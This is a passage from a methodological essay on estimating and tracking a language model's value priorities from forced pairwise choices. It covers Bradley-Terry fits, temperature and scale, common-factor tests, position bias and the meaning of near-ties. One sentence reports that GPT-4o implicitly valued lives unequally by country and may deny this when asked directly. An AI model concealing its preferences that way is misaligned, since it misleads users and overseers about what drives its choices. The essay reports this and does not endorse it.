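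*Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) builds the rank interval from intervals for the differences between scores. This suits small sets of values better because a difference already takes the covariance into account. A simple version uses the Bonferroni correction, which widens each interval to allow for the number of comparisons. Privacy has four rivals, so its intervals need 2.5 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. With 100 comparisons per pair, these are its margins:

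- −1.0 ± 0.36 against honesty
- −0.5 ± 0.34 against avoiding harm
- 0.05 ± 0.34 against helpfulness
- 1.2 ± 0.38 against creativity

Only the interval for helpfulness contains zero, so privacy ranks third or fourth. With 25 comparisons per pair, the intervals are twice as wide and the one for avoiding harm also contains zero, so privacy could rank anywhere from second to fourth. A published rank of 3 would not show this difference in uncertainty.

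A similar correction is necessary when a researcher tests many margins for change. Sixteen values have fifteen adjacent margins. If none had changed, fifteen independent tests at the 5% level would still give at least one false alarm 54% of the time. *evalci* offers Holm's procedure, which is less conservative than the Bonferroni correction, for comparisons between models, and the same method works for margins.

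### Sorting again at each date

Sorting the values at each date and subtracting each utility from the one above it makes every margin zero or positive, whatever the true order. If two values are exactly tied, random error will put one ahead, and sorting turns that error into a lead. The average lead is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. For privacy and helpfulness, with a standard error of 0.134, a true tie would produce an average margin of 0.11, which is twice their actual margin.

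This error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. If the first measurement used 400 comparisons per pair and the second 100, a tie would appear to widen from 0.05 to 0.11. Sorting also hides reversals, since a margin that goes from 0.05 to −0.05 appears as 0.05 both times.

A signed margin avoids this at the second date by keeping the order from the first. But the first estimate is still biased, because the same data are used both to choose the higher value and to measure the margin. On average, a tied pair will therefore show a lead of 0.8 standard errors at the first date and zero at the second. The margin will seem to have narrowed even though nothing changed, and half of all tied pairs will seem to have reversed. Randomly splitting the first date's prompts, then using one half to fix the order and the other to measure the margin, removes this bias but doubles the variance of the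 first estimate. Using an earlier measurement of the same model to fix the order avoids that increase.

### Picking out extreme margins

Trouble of the same kind arises whenever researchers choose pairs for their measured margins. A pair with an unusually large estimate has probably had some luck as well as a large true margin, and the luck will not repeat. On re-measurement its margin will tend to move back towards the average, an effect known as regression to the mean. If the true margins and the errors both follow normal distributions, the expected second measurement is

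average + r × (first measurement − average)

where r is the variance of the true margins divided by the variance of the measured ones. Take a large set of pairs whose true margins average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and suppose that the standard error is also 0.2. Then r is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04), or one half. Pairs that measured 1.1 will average 0.8 the next time, and pairs that measured 0.1 will average 0.3, even if the model is unchanged.

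Researchers who track only the widest margins would wrongly conclude that strong priorities weaken, while those who track only the narrowest would wrongly conclude that narrow margins widen, and might miss some that really are narrowing. Splitting the prompts also helps here, using one half to choose the pairs and the other to measure them. Researchers can also measure the unchanged model twice and compare the apparent shifts with those after the update.

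*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) contains a mild form of this selection. It tests whether models do better work when success would bring about an outcome they prefer. The study fits utilities with the method of Mazeika and colleagues, then pairs outcomes from the top third of a model's ranking with outcomes from the bottom third. The fitted gaps in those pairs will be larger than the true ones, but probably only slightly, because sampling from whole thirds is less selective than taking the very top and bottom, and all 28 fits predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The error would matter more if somebody later re-measured the same pairs and interpreted smaller gaps as a change in the models.

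### Very large margins

If a model picks honesty 20 times out of 20, the estimated margin is ln(20/0), which is infinite. Indirect comparisons through other values can make it finite, but not if honesty wins every comparison it is in. Software then needs a penalty that pulls extreme estimates toward zero, and the result depends on the penalty's strength. For a single pair, a common penalty is equivalent to adding half a choice to each side, which gives a margin of ln(20.5/0.5), or 3.7. Adding a whole choice gives 3.0, and adding a tenth gives 5.3. The data alone show only that the margin is probably above 1.6, the lower end of an exact 95% interval.

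Turner and Firth's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* describes a software package that includes a bias-reduced fit, which removes the main part of the bias in ordinary maximum likelihood. This fit always gives a definite answer, but it cannot add information that the choices lack. The choice of penalty affects margins more than rank orders. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) ranked a set of methods with Bradley-Terry, repeated the fit with several penalties and with none, and found that the order was not sensitive to the choice.

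Large margins are poorly measured even when they are finite, because the informative answers are the rare ones that go against the favourite.

| True margin | Choice probability | SE with 100 direct comparisons | Comparisons for an SE of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.31 | 238 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.75 | 1,415 |

When a model chooses one value almost every time, a single answer can change the estimated margin substantially. With half a choice added to each value's count, going from 20 out of 20 to 19 out of 20 cuts the margin from 3.7 to 2.6, while going from 10 out of 20 to 11 raises it only from 0 to 0.19. Any average of changes in log-odds will therefore depend heavily on these near-unanimous pairs. It is safer to report their margins as lower bounds, such as "above 1.6", or to compare their choice probabilities.

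### Choosing the next pair by the last fit

Adaptive methods add another complication because they use early results to decide what to ask next. Mazeika and colleagues refit the utilities after each batch of queries, then choose from untried pairs, favouring outcomes that have similar utilities and have been compared few times. If too few pairs meet the thresholds for these two criteria, they loosen the thresholds and, if necessary, add random pairs. This method predicted preferences more accurately than random sampling with the same number of queries.

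The method estimates narrow margins more precisely but wide ones less precisely. Most of the later queries go to evenly matched pairs, because comparing them gives the most information. Estimates of wide margins then depend more on chains of narrow ones, whose errors add up. In the extreme case, a researcher with 1,000 comparisons of the invented model would use all of them on the four adjacent pairs instead of dividing them among all ten pairs.

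| Margin | SE with 100 comparisons of every pair | SE with 250 of each adjacent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty over avoiding harm | 0.141 | 0.130 |
| Privacy over helpfulness | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| Honesty over creativity | 0.166 | 0.268 |

Comparing only adjacent values makes the adjacent margins slightly more precise and the margin from top to bottom much less precise. It also leaves only one series of comparisons linking any two values, so there is no way to test whether margins add up as the formula requires. The procedure of Mazeika and colleagues includes random pairs, which allow a partial test.

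Their method does not measure any particular near-tie precisely, however. It only considers untried pairs, so it never returns to one, and 20 answers about evenly matched options have a standard error of 0.45 on their own. It spreads its comparisons over many close pairs, which suits ordering 500 outcomes but not tracking one margin between two dates. An optional last step uses the fit to label untried pairs where the winner's predicted probability is high enough, then runs the fit once more. Those labels contain no new observations, so a standard error that counted them as data would be too small for the wide margins, which have the least direct evidence.

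Researchers in educational assessment, who use adaptive pairing to mark essays by comparing them two at a time, have found a further problem with it. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* shows by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate a standard measure of reliability, which can exceed 0.8 even when the judgements are random. A likely reason is that an essay that wins early by luck is then paired with other early winners. It beats about half of them, and in the fit these results count as further evidence that it belongs near the top. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) notes that one assessment company made its pairing less adaptive because of such concerns and another stopped work on an adaptive scheme, although adaptive pairing needs fewer judgements for the same reliability.

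Querying a language model costs little, so a study of a few dozen values can compare every pair equally often. If the set is too large for that, the researcher can choose the pairs adaptively at the first date, then collect new answers for those same pairs at both dates. Choosing pairs separately at each date would give the two fits different errors, and some of the difference between them would look like a change in the model.

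## When all margins change together: noise, temperature and scale

Suppose every margin in the invented model halves after an update. Honesty's lead over avoiding harm drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and its lead over creativity from 2.2 to 1.1, so the model picks honesty over creativity 75% of the time instead of 90%. The update may have weakened all the model's priorities, or it may have left them unchanged and made the choices noisier. Forced choices alone are not enough to tell which happened, because the choice rates depend only on the ratio of utility differences to noise.

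### Why choices cannot separate utility from noise

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. When the answer has to be "A" or "B", the softmax formula turns the two logits, zA and zB, into probabilities at temperature T:

P(A) = exp(zA/T) / (exp(zA/T) + exp(zB/T))

Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking the logarithm gives

log-odds of A = (zA − zB) / T

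A logit gap of 0.5 produces a choice probability of 62% at a temperature of 1, 56% at 2 and 88% at 0.25. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds on every question. At temperatures close to zero, the model picks the option with the higher logit every time, so its choices no longer show how large the logit gap is.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this sampling rule is the same as adding random noise to each logit, multiplied by the temperature, and picking the highest total. They also write the logit gap as an underlying difference in utility, VA − VB, multiplied by a factor κ (kappa), which gives

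log-odds of A = (κ/T) × (VA − VB)

The scale is κ/T, which equals κ at a temperature of 1. If a provider doesn't disclose the temperature, nobody outside can tell a fall in κ from a rise in T. Even when the temperature is known, κ can't be separated from the size of the utility differences, because the two appear only as a product. Halving κ has the same effect on choices as halving every difference in utility.

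Thurstone's formula has the same gap, since doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. It also allows the noise to rise for one value alone. If the five invented utilities are Thurstone means, each value has a variance of 1, and every pair is compared 100 times, honesty wins about 311 of its 400 comparisons and avoiding harm wins about 254. If honesty's variance then rises to 9, perhaps because the model reacts very differently to different kinds of lie, honesty wins only about 257 and avoiding harm wins about 261. Honesty's mean is unchanged, and it still beats avoiding harm in 56% of their direct comparisons. But a Bradley-Terry fit to equally frequent comparisons orders the values by their total wins, so it would now rank avoiding harm above honesty.

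In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere described this problem in models of consumer choice. Each coefficient in a fitted logit model is a taste multiplied by a scale, and the scale falls as the noise rises, so the coefficients for two groups of shoppers can all differ even if the groups have the same tastes. Swait and Louviere first tested whether one set of coefficients is a multiple of the other and, if so, whether the multiple is 1. The same procedure works for comparing one language model at two dates.

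### What temperature does to orders and margins

As *Speak vs. Know* (2026) notes, changing the temperature cannot change which answer to a single prompt is the most likely. It can, however, change which value has the higher average choice probability across several prompts. Suppose honesty's logit is 4 higher than its rival's in one dilemma and 1 lower in two others. At a temperature of 0, the model picks honesty in one dilemma out of three, or 33%. The average choice probability for honesty rises to 51% at a temperature of 1 and 55% at 2. At low temperatures, the average depends mostly on how many dilemmas each value wins, while at high temperatures the size of the logit gaps matters more.

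In practice, temperature seems to have little effect on the order. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) used pairwise comparisons to rank fifteen countries with Llama-3.3-70B, and compared the rankings at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 with the ranking at 1. The rank correlation was at least 0.976 at every temperature, and countries moved by about half a place or less on average. Didenko and colleagues compared a temperature of 0 with the settings that vendors recommend, and found no significant difference for any of eleven models on either of their two cultural axes.

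Differences in strength are more sensitive to temperature. In the study of countries, the researchers also tested whether the model's choices differed between contexts. They found significant differences in 22 of 60 tests at a temperature of 1, and in 25 to 31 at lower temperatures. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which measures political leanings, reports that the differences between the personas that models had adopted gradually faded as the temperature rose. The curves for Google's Gemma models were nearly flat, possibly because their logit gaps are so large that dividing them by 2 still leaves a near-certain choice.

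Noise can also look like better behaviour. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) includes a task that measures how closely models' choices match stated probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut the average error of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 from 17.6 to 9.1 percentage points. But the added noise moves choice probabilities towards one half whatever the target is, so the smaller error does not show that the model became better at following the instruction. Similarly, if a developer wanted two values to count equally, an update that only added noise could look like progress towards that goal.

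The obvious precaution is to use the same temperature and top-p at both dates. Top-p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, an option that has a 92% probability is the only one left, so the model picks it every time and the measured margin is infinite instead of 2.4. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 to avoid this.

Reading the logits directly is better still, because then neither setting matters. Researchers can do this with open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. For the closed models in their study, Buchanan and Foster could get token probabilities from Google but not from Anthropic or OpenAI. But reading logits removes only the noise that sampling adds. If training shrinks all the logit gaps, a researcher who reads the logits still sees the same halved margins.

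### What has to be true of the noise

Bradley-Terry assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every comparison, which economists call the Fechnerian assumption. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that with no assumption about the noise, choices reveal nothing, not even which of two options has the higher utility. This is because the noise can be lopsided. Suppose A's utility exceeds B's by 1 on 60% of occasions and falls short by 2 on the other 40%. The chooser picks A 60% of the time, although A's utility is 0.2 lower on average.

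If the noise is symmetric, an option with a choice probability above one half has the higher utility. Comparing the sizes of two margins requires the full Fechnerian assumption, which fails in Thurstone's example, where pairs with equal choice probabilities are unequal distances apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a practical example, a dataset on risky choices that favoured alternatives to expected utility theory when the analysts assumed constant noise, but not when they let it vary.

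Their remedy uses response times, because people take longer to choose between options that are close in utility. If people pick A more often than B, and their choices of B are not much faster than their choices of A, then A has the higher utility whatever the shape of the noise. Response time has no obvious equivalent when a language model gives a one-letter answer, because the model does about the same amount of computation however close the options are. The length of a model's written reasoning might work as a substitute if it grows as the options get closer in utility.

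### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster estimated the scale in a setting where utility has a natural unit. They gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with 12% and 20%. The models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. Across the portfolios, expected returns ran from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The study assumes that a portfolio's utility is

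V = μ − βR

Here μ is the expected return in percent, R is the variance plus μ², and β is risk aversion. One unit of utility equals one percentage point of return when R is fixed. The logit gap between two portfolios is κ times the difference in μ, minus κβ times the difference in R. Regressing the gaps on these two differences gives the coefficients κ and −κβ. Dividing the second by the first cancels κ and leaves −β.

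For the seven open-weight models, the researchers read the logits for 680 pairs in both orders, so there was no sampling error. For the five closed models, they used 400 pairs in both orders and sampled 20 answers to each version at a temperature of 1. The last column of the table below converts each scale into the probability that a model would choose an option that leads by one utility unit.

| Model | Scale (κ) | Risk aversion (β) | Choice probability for a lead of one unit |
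|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.004 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | 74% |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 0.003 | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | 62% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.004 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 59% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.003 | 58% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 | 57% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.008 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 0.005 | 54% |
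| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.011 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.009 | 51% |

The largest scale is 38 times the smallest, while risk aversion varies less than fourfold, from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Gemma 4 has much larger raw margins than Llama 3.1 (8B) mostly because it acts more decisively on a given difference in utility, so the margins don't show that it puts far more value on its investments.

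Buchanan and Foster also checked whether the choices were consistent. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, were rare. But adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two changed the log-odds between those two in every model, and so did changing the position of the options. They conclude that the order of a model's preferences is relatively stable but their strength is not, and that this instability affects actual choices only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options.

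That conclusion concerns one version of a model under different presentations, so it doesn't establish that margins drift more than orders do from one update to the next. The measure of instability also depends on the scale. For the test with a third portfolio, it is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in log-odds and 1 means no change. Gemma 4 had the lowest average score, 0.122, and Llama 3.1 (8B) had the highest, 0.920. Treated as single comparisons, these scores correspond to changes of about 2.7 and 0.16 in log-odds. Dividing by each model's scale gives 1.8 and about 4 units of utility, so Llama's change is now the larger one. The conversion is rough because each score is an average over many comparisons, but it suggests that a decisive model can look unstable because its log-odds are large.

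Other results in the study support separating the scale from the trade-off. When the researchers replaced their 680 pairs, chosen to make the estimates precise, with a random selection, the scale rose by between 7% and 47% in all seven open-weight models, while risk aversion changed by at most 12%. The models and the wording stayed the same, so anyone comparing raw margins would have seen an apparent general strengthening of preferences that came entirely from the choice of questions.

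Training can also set scale and risk aversion separately. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards the same, nearly zero, risk aversion, with target scales of 1, 2 and 4. The measured scales were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. For the copy with a scale of 1, they report a risk aversion of 0.000087 against a target of 0.0001, and for another model, 0.00456 against a target of 0.0045. Both differences are small, but each is more than three standard errors, so the targets fall outside the 95% confidence intervals, contrary to what the paper states.

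Risk aversion was much less steady when the wording changed. With the options in a compact table, the estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, and Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised the scale in all four, nearly fivefold for Llama 3.1 (8B). Risk aversion rose in two of them and fell in the other two. Dividing out the scale therefore removes one source of false change, but the models still have to be asked in the same way each time.

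### Testing for one common factor

Portfolios have a unit and values such as honesty do not, so κ cannot be estimated for values at a single date. What researchers can estimate is how much the scale has changed between two dates, provided that the underlying utilities have kept their proportions. They fit the data from both dates in two ways:

- In the free fit, each date has its own utilities. With K values that makes 2(K − 1) free numbers, since one utility at each date only fixes the zero.
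- In the common-factor fit, the utilities at the second date are those at the first multiplied by a single number c. That makes K − 1 utilities plus c, or K free numbers.

The free fit's log-likelihood is always at least as high as the common-factor fit's, because the free fit includes every solution available to the other. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If one common factor explains the change, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2(K − 1) − K, or K − 2, degrees of freedom. With five values, there are three degrees of freedom, and the statistic exceeds 7.81 by chance only 5% of the time.

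The next table applies the test to two changes in the invented model. In one, all four adjacent margins halve. In the other, honesty's utility falls from 1.6 to 1.15, so only the first margin closes. Each pair is compared 400 times at each date, and the counts match the true choice probabilities exactly to exclude sampling error.

| | First date | All four halve | Only the first closes |
|---|---|---|---|
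| Honesty over avoiding harm | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Avoiding harm over privacy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Privacy over helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness over creativity | 1.15 | 0.575 | 1.15 |
| Best common factor (c) | – | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Likelihood-ratio statistic | – | 0 | 22 |

When all the margins halve, a common factor of 0.50 reproduces the second date perfectly and the statistic is zero (with real data it would average about 3). The 95% confidence interval for the factor is roughly 0.43 to 0.57. When only honesty falls, the best-fitting common factor is 0.85. With that factor, honesty's fitted lead over avoiding harm is 0.31 at the first date and 0.26 at the second, while the true leads are 0.5 and 0.05. The statistic is 22, which rules out a common factor.

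With 100 comparisons of each pair, the same fall would give a statistic of only 5.6, which is not significant. To have an 80% chance of rejecting the common factor, we would need about 195 comparisons of every pair at each date, somewhat more than the 150 needed to detect honesty's fall. If the common factor is not rejected, a second test, with one degree of freedom, checks whether c is 1. This test needs far fewer comparisons, since about 30 of every pair would usually be enough to detect a halving of all the margins.

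The test's first limitation is that it treats answers as independent, so repeated answers to the same prompts make the statistic too large. To avoid this, researchers can use one answer per prompt, or run the equivalent test on the fitted utilities with a covariance matrix estimated by bootstrapping whole prompts.

Some noise also doesn't shrink all margins by the same factor. If the updated model answered at random on a fifth of the questions, a margin of 0.5 would shrink to 0.40, or 79% of its size, and a margin of 2.2 would shrink to 1.52, or 69%. These percentages are close enough that few studies would collect enough data to distinguish this effect from a change of scale.

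A rejection is also ambiguous, because it doesn't prove that the underlying utilities have changed their proportions. Some pairs may have become harder to compare, or the model's choices may now vary more between dilemmas. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) separates these two explanations in human choices. In one experiment on snacks, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks. Bradley-Terry would then predict that 88% favour KitKat over fruit snacks, but only 61% did. Fruit and chocolate may be hard to compare, or the sample may have mixed people who always choose chocolate with people who always choose fruit, none of whom found the choice difficult. Si found that differences between people explained the data well without any variation in difficulty.

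For a language model, the dilemmas take the place of the people. A 60% probability of choosing honesty can mean that the model gives mixed answers to every dilemma, or that it always picks honesty in 60% of them and never in the rest. Researchers can tell which is true by looking at the probabilities for individual prompts, or at repeated answers to each one.

### Exchange rates, ratios and anchors

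A second approach is to use quantities in which the scale cancels. Risk aversion in the portfolio study is one, because it is a ratio of two coefficients. Another is an exchange rate, the number of units of one good that a model treats as equal to a given amount of another.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates from forced choices between quantities, such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries. For each good X they fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

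U(N) = a ln(N) + b

*Utility Engineering* calculates how many units of one good match a given amount of another by setting their utility curves equal and solving for the quantity. Multiplying every utility by the same number also multiplies the curves' coefficients, a and b, by that number, so the solution stays the same. For GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, although the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

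Suppose both countries have a slope of 1 in log-odds units. An exchange rate of ten to one then means that b is ln(10), or 2.3, higher for Japan, so the model saves one person in Japan over one in the United States 91% of the time. If the scale halves, the slopes fall to 0.5 and the difference in b falls to 1.15. The model then saves the person in Japan 76% of the time, but the exchange rate is still ten to one.

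Exchange rates need goods that come in quantities. A researcher could build some for values, for instance by varying how many people a lie would protect, but the result would describe that kind of lie rather than honesty in general. A ratio of margins is simpler. Honesty leads avoiding harm by 0.5 and creativity by 2.2, so the first margin is 23% of the second. The ratio is still 23% after all the margins halve, but it falls to 3% if honesty's utility drops to 1.15. The margin in the denominator should be well away from zero, or small errors in it will cause large errors in the ratio.

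Some researchers include an anchor option, such as "do nothing", and set its utility to zero. This fixes the origin of the scale, so a positive utility means that the model prefers an option to doing nothing, and a negative one means the reverse. The anchor doesn't fix the unit, however. If doing nothing sits at zero in the invented model, halving the scale still takes honesty from 1.6 to 0.8 and creativity from −0.6 to −0.3, while the anchor stays at zero.

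Fixing the unit takes two anchors. A researcher might define the distance between "do nothing" and "receive 100 dollars" as one unit and express every margin in it. But this assumes that the distance between the anchors has not changed. If the whole scale shrinks, that distance shrinks in the same proportion as every other margin, so the rescaled margins do not show the change.

The anchors are still useful as a control. If an update that should affect only honesty also halves the log-odds between sums of money, the likelier explanation is that the model's choices have become noisier. If its choices about money stay as decisive and only the margins between values shrink, a general increase in noise is not the cause. The control pairs should be ones the model gets right perhaps 75% to 90% of the time, because a pair it never gets wrong is a poor measure of noise.

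### Is uniform shrinkage a change of priorities?

Suppose the tests show that every margin between values has halved. Whether the model's priorities have changed then depends on what the word means.

Economists usually treat the scale as a nuisance to remove before comparing tastes. On that view, priorities are trade-offs, and a change in scale leaves them intact. The model still ranks its values in the same order and trades them off at the same rates, and the distance from honesty to avoiding harm is still the same fraction of the distance from honesty to creativity. The model only acts on its values less consistently. Counting this as a change of priorities would also have the odd result that anyone could change a model's priorities by turning up the temperature.

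The other view rests on what happens to users. In 10,000 conflicts between honesty and creativity, the original model picks creativity about 1,000 times, and the model with halved margins picks it about 2,500 times. If the developer wanted the model to choose honesty almost always, the second model fails two and a half times as often, and its unchanged exchange rates don't help the people it misleads.

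Which view is more useful depends partly on the temperature at which people run the model. At a temperature of 0, halving every logit gap changes no answers, because each gap keeps its sign. At a temperature of 1, it has the effect just described. The cause also matters, because an operator can quickly undo a change of temperature, while a smaller κ is part of the model's weights and would take a lower temperature or more training to offset.

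Researchers don't have to settle the definition before publishing. They can report the common factor with its confidence interval, along with the margins at the second date divided by that factor. For the halved model, the factor is 0.50 and the division gives the original margins of 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 1.15. If the common-factor test fails, as it does when only honesty falls, researchers should publish the separate margins for each date, because dividing by 0.85 would spread honesty's loss over all five values.

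## What a near-tie can mean

A fall in the scale pulls every margin towards zero, but a single margin can also be close to zero while the others are wide. The cause of a near-tie affects what the model is likely to do next. The table shows four invented models that choose honesty over avoiding harm about half the time. Half of the dilemmas are about hurt feelings and half are about physical danger. Each cell shows how often the model chose honesty.

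| Cause | Feelings, honesty listed first | Feelings, honesty listed second | Danger, honesty listed first | Danger, honesty listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mixture | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Position | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Difficulty | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

### Indifference or a mixture of prompts

An indifferent model chooses each option with probability near one half on most prompts, so a small update changes many of its choices. If an update adds 0.5 to the log-odds of honesty in every dilemma, the indifferent model's probability of choosing honesty rises from 50% to 62%. The same update raises the mixed model's average only from 50% to 55%, because that model already strongly favored one option in each kind of dilemma.

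The mixed model's margin depends instead on which prompts are selected. If 70% of the dilemmas at the second date are about feelings and 30% about danger, the model chooses honesty with probability 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. The measured margin rises from 0 to 0.66 although the model is the same. With about 150 independent comparisons at each date, a researcher would usually find this change statistically significant. Using the same prompts at both dates prevents the error, as does measuring a separate margin for each kind of dilemma, which here would be 2.2 for feelings and −2.2 for danger at both dates.

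Researchers who don't know in advance which features of a prompt matter can sample each prompt several times. With ten answers per prompt, the indifferent model picks honesty three to seven times on 89% of prompts, while the mixed model does so on only 7%. This check needs a temperature above zero or direct access to the logits.

### Ties that come from position

If a model always picks the option listed first, averaging over both orders gives each option exactly 50%, whatever the options are. Looking at the two orders separately reveals this position bias. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this behaviour as indifference, but a strong position bias could also hide a real preference.

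With few answers per pair, position bias and indifference are hard to distinguish. The Center for AI Safety marks a pair as a "tie" in its data files if the model's pick changed when the order did, or if the model refused to answer. With one answer per order, an indifferent model with no position bias would change its pick on half of all pairs by chance, so one such tie is little help in distinguishing them. Over many pairs, a position-driven model keeps picking the same slot, while an indifferent one picks the first slot in both orders about as often as the second. The files list the winner in each order, so readers can check for these patterns.

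*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 configurations of open-weight models on 5,144 situations, including the dilemmas of Chiu and colleagues. They presented every pair of responses in both orders at a temperature of zero. Option order had a significant effect in all 18 configurations that gave enough valid answers for this test. Ten favoured option A and eight favoured the other option, with choice rates for A between 39% and 66%.

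Those rates understate how often position decided the answer. At a temperature of zero, a model that always prefers the same option regardless of order answers A exactly half the time. Ministral 8B answered A 66% of the time, so it must have picked A in both orders on at least 31% of pairs. Position could also affect a model with a rate of 50%, because a lean towards A on some pairs could cancel a lean towards B on others.

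### Hard comparisons

A model may also choose almost at random between two options of different utility because they are hard to compare. Choice theorists represent this with a moderate utility model, which divides the difference in utility by a difficulty c that is specific to the pair:

P(A over B) = F((uA − uB) / c(A, B))

F is an increasing curve, such as the Bradley-Terry curve. With that curve, a utility difference of 1 gives a choice probability of 73% if the difficulty is 1, and 52% if the difficulty is 10. The difficulties must behave like distances, so that c(A, C) is never more than c(A, B) + c(B, C). Thurstone's formula with a separate variance for each item is a special case, in which the difficulty is √(σA² + σB²).

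Allowing difficulty to vary relaxes strong stochastic transitivity, a rule that Bradley-Terry imposes. Under this rule, if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least one half, the probability that A beats C must be at least the larger of the two. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that it exceed the smaller, unless all three probabilities are equal. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) credits He and Natenzon with proving that choices fit a moderate utility model exactly when they satisfy the moderate rule.

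Slightly improving one option is a way to test whether a near-tie reflects a difficult comparison. Suppose a model picks protecting the privacy of 900 people over correcting a false news story 55% of the time, and picks protecting 1,000 people over protecting 900 90% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds add up, so the model should pick protecting 1,000 people over correcting the story 92% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the original near-tie was not simple indifference. Utilities of 4.2 for protecting 1,000 people, 2.0 for protecting 900 and 0 for correcting the story would reproduce the 55%, 90% and 60% if the difficulty is 1 between the two privacy options, 10.4 between protecting 1,000 people and correcting the story, and 10 between protecting 900 and correcting the story.

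The same result could come from a mixture of priorities, with the model putting privacy first in some contexts and accuracy in others, regardless of the number of people. The model would then strongly favor one value on individual prompts, whereas in a hard comparison its probability of choosing either value would be near one half on most prompts.

The pattern across three options can also help distinguish a mixture of orderings from varying difficulty. Any single ordering agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture of orderings their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. In Si's first example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C only 60%. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, so no mixture can produce this pattern. A difficult comparison between A and C can produce it, but only if difficulties need not behave like distances.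 In Si's second example, each of the three statements holds two thirds of the time, so the sum is exactly 2. Three equally common orderings would produce that cycle, but varying difficulty could not, because it never reverses which option wins more often.

Margins take more comparisons to measure when some pairs are harder to judge than others. According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), choice probabilities can be estimated meaningfully under strong stochastic transitivity, but moderate stochastic transitivity is too weak an assumption. Researchers who suspect that some pairs are unusually hard therefore can't rely on indirect comparisons and need many direct ones for each pair that matters.

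### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a language model's choices come from several orderings, each consistent in itself. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, from the Moral Machine experiment
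- which of two US cities has more inhabitants
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in a task, in both orders and under four wordings, with repeated samples.

The researchers first tested strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked the items by average win rate. For every three items, they measured how far the probability of choosing the highest-ranked over the lowest-ranked fell below the larger of the probabilities for the other two pairs. Sampling error alone causes some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve for choice probability that never falls as the gap in average win rate grows, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all combinations of model and task.

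The excess remained when the wording and order were held fixed. On the Moral Machine task, its median over the eight combinations of wording and order ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. On city populations, it was only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

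This rules out Bradley-Terry and any other formula with the same noise for every item, but not a single ordering whose comparisons vary in difficulty. For example, if A, B and C have Thurstone means of 1, 0 and −0.1 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, then A beats B 84% of the time, B beats C 51%, and A beats C only 64%. This breaks the strong rule without a second ordering. Cycles like the one with the athlete are better evidence for a mixture, but the average shortfall combines them with milder violations.

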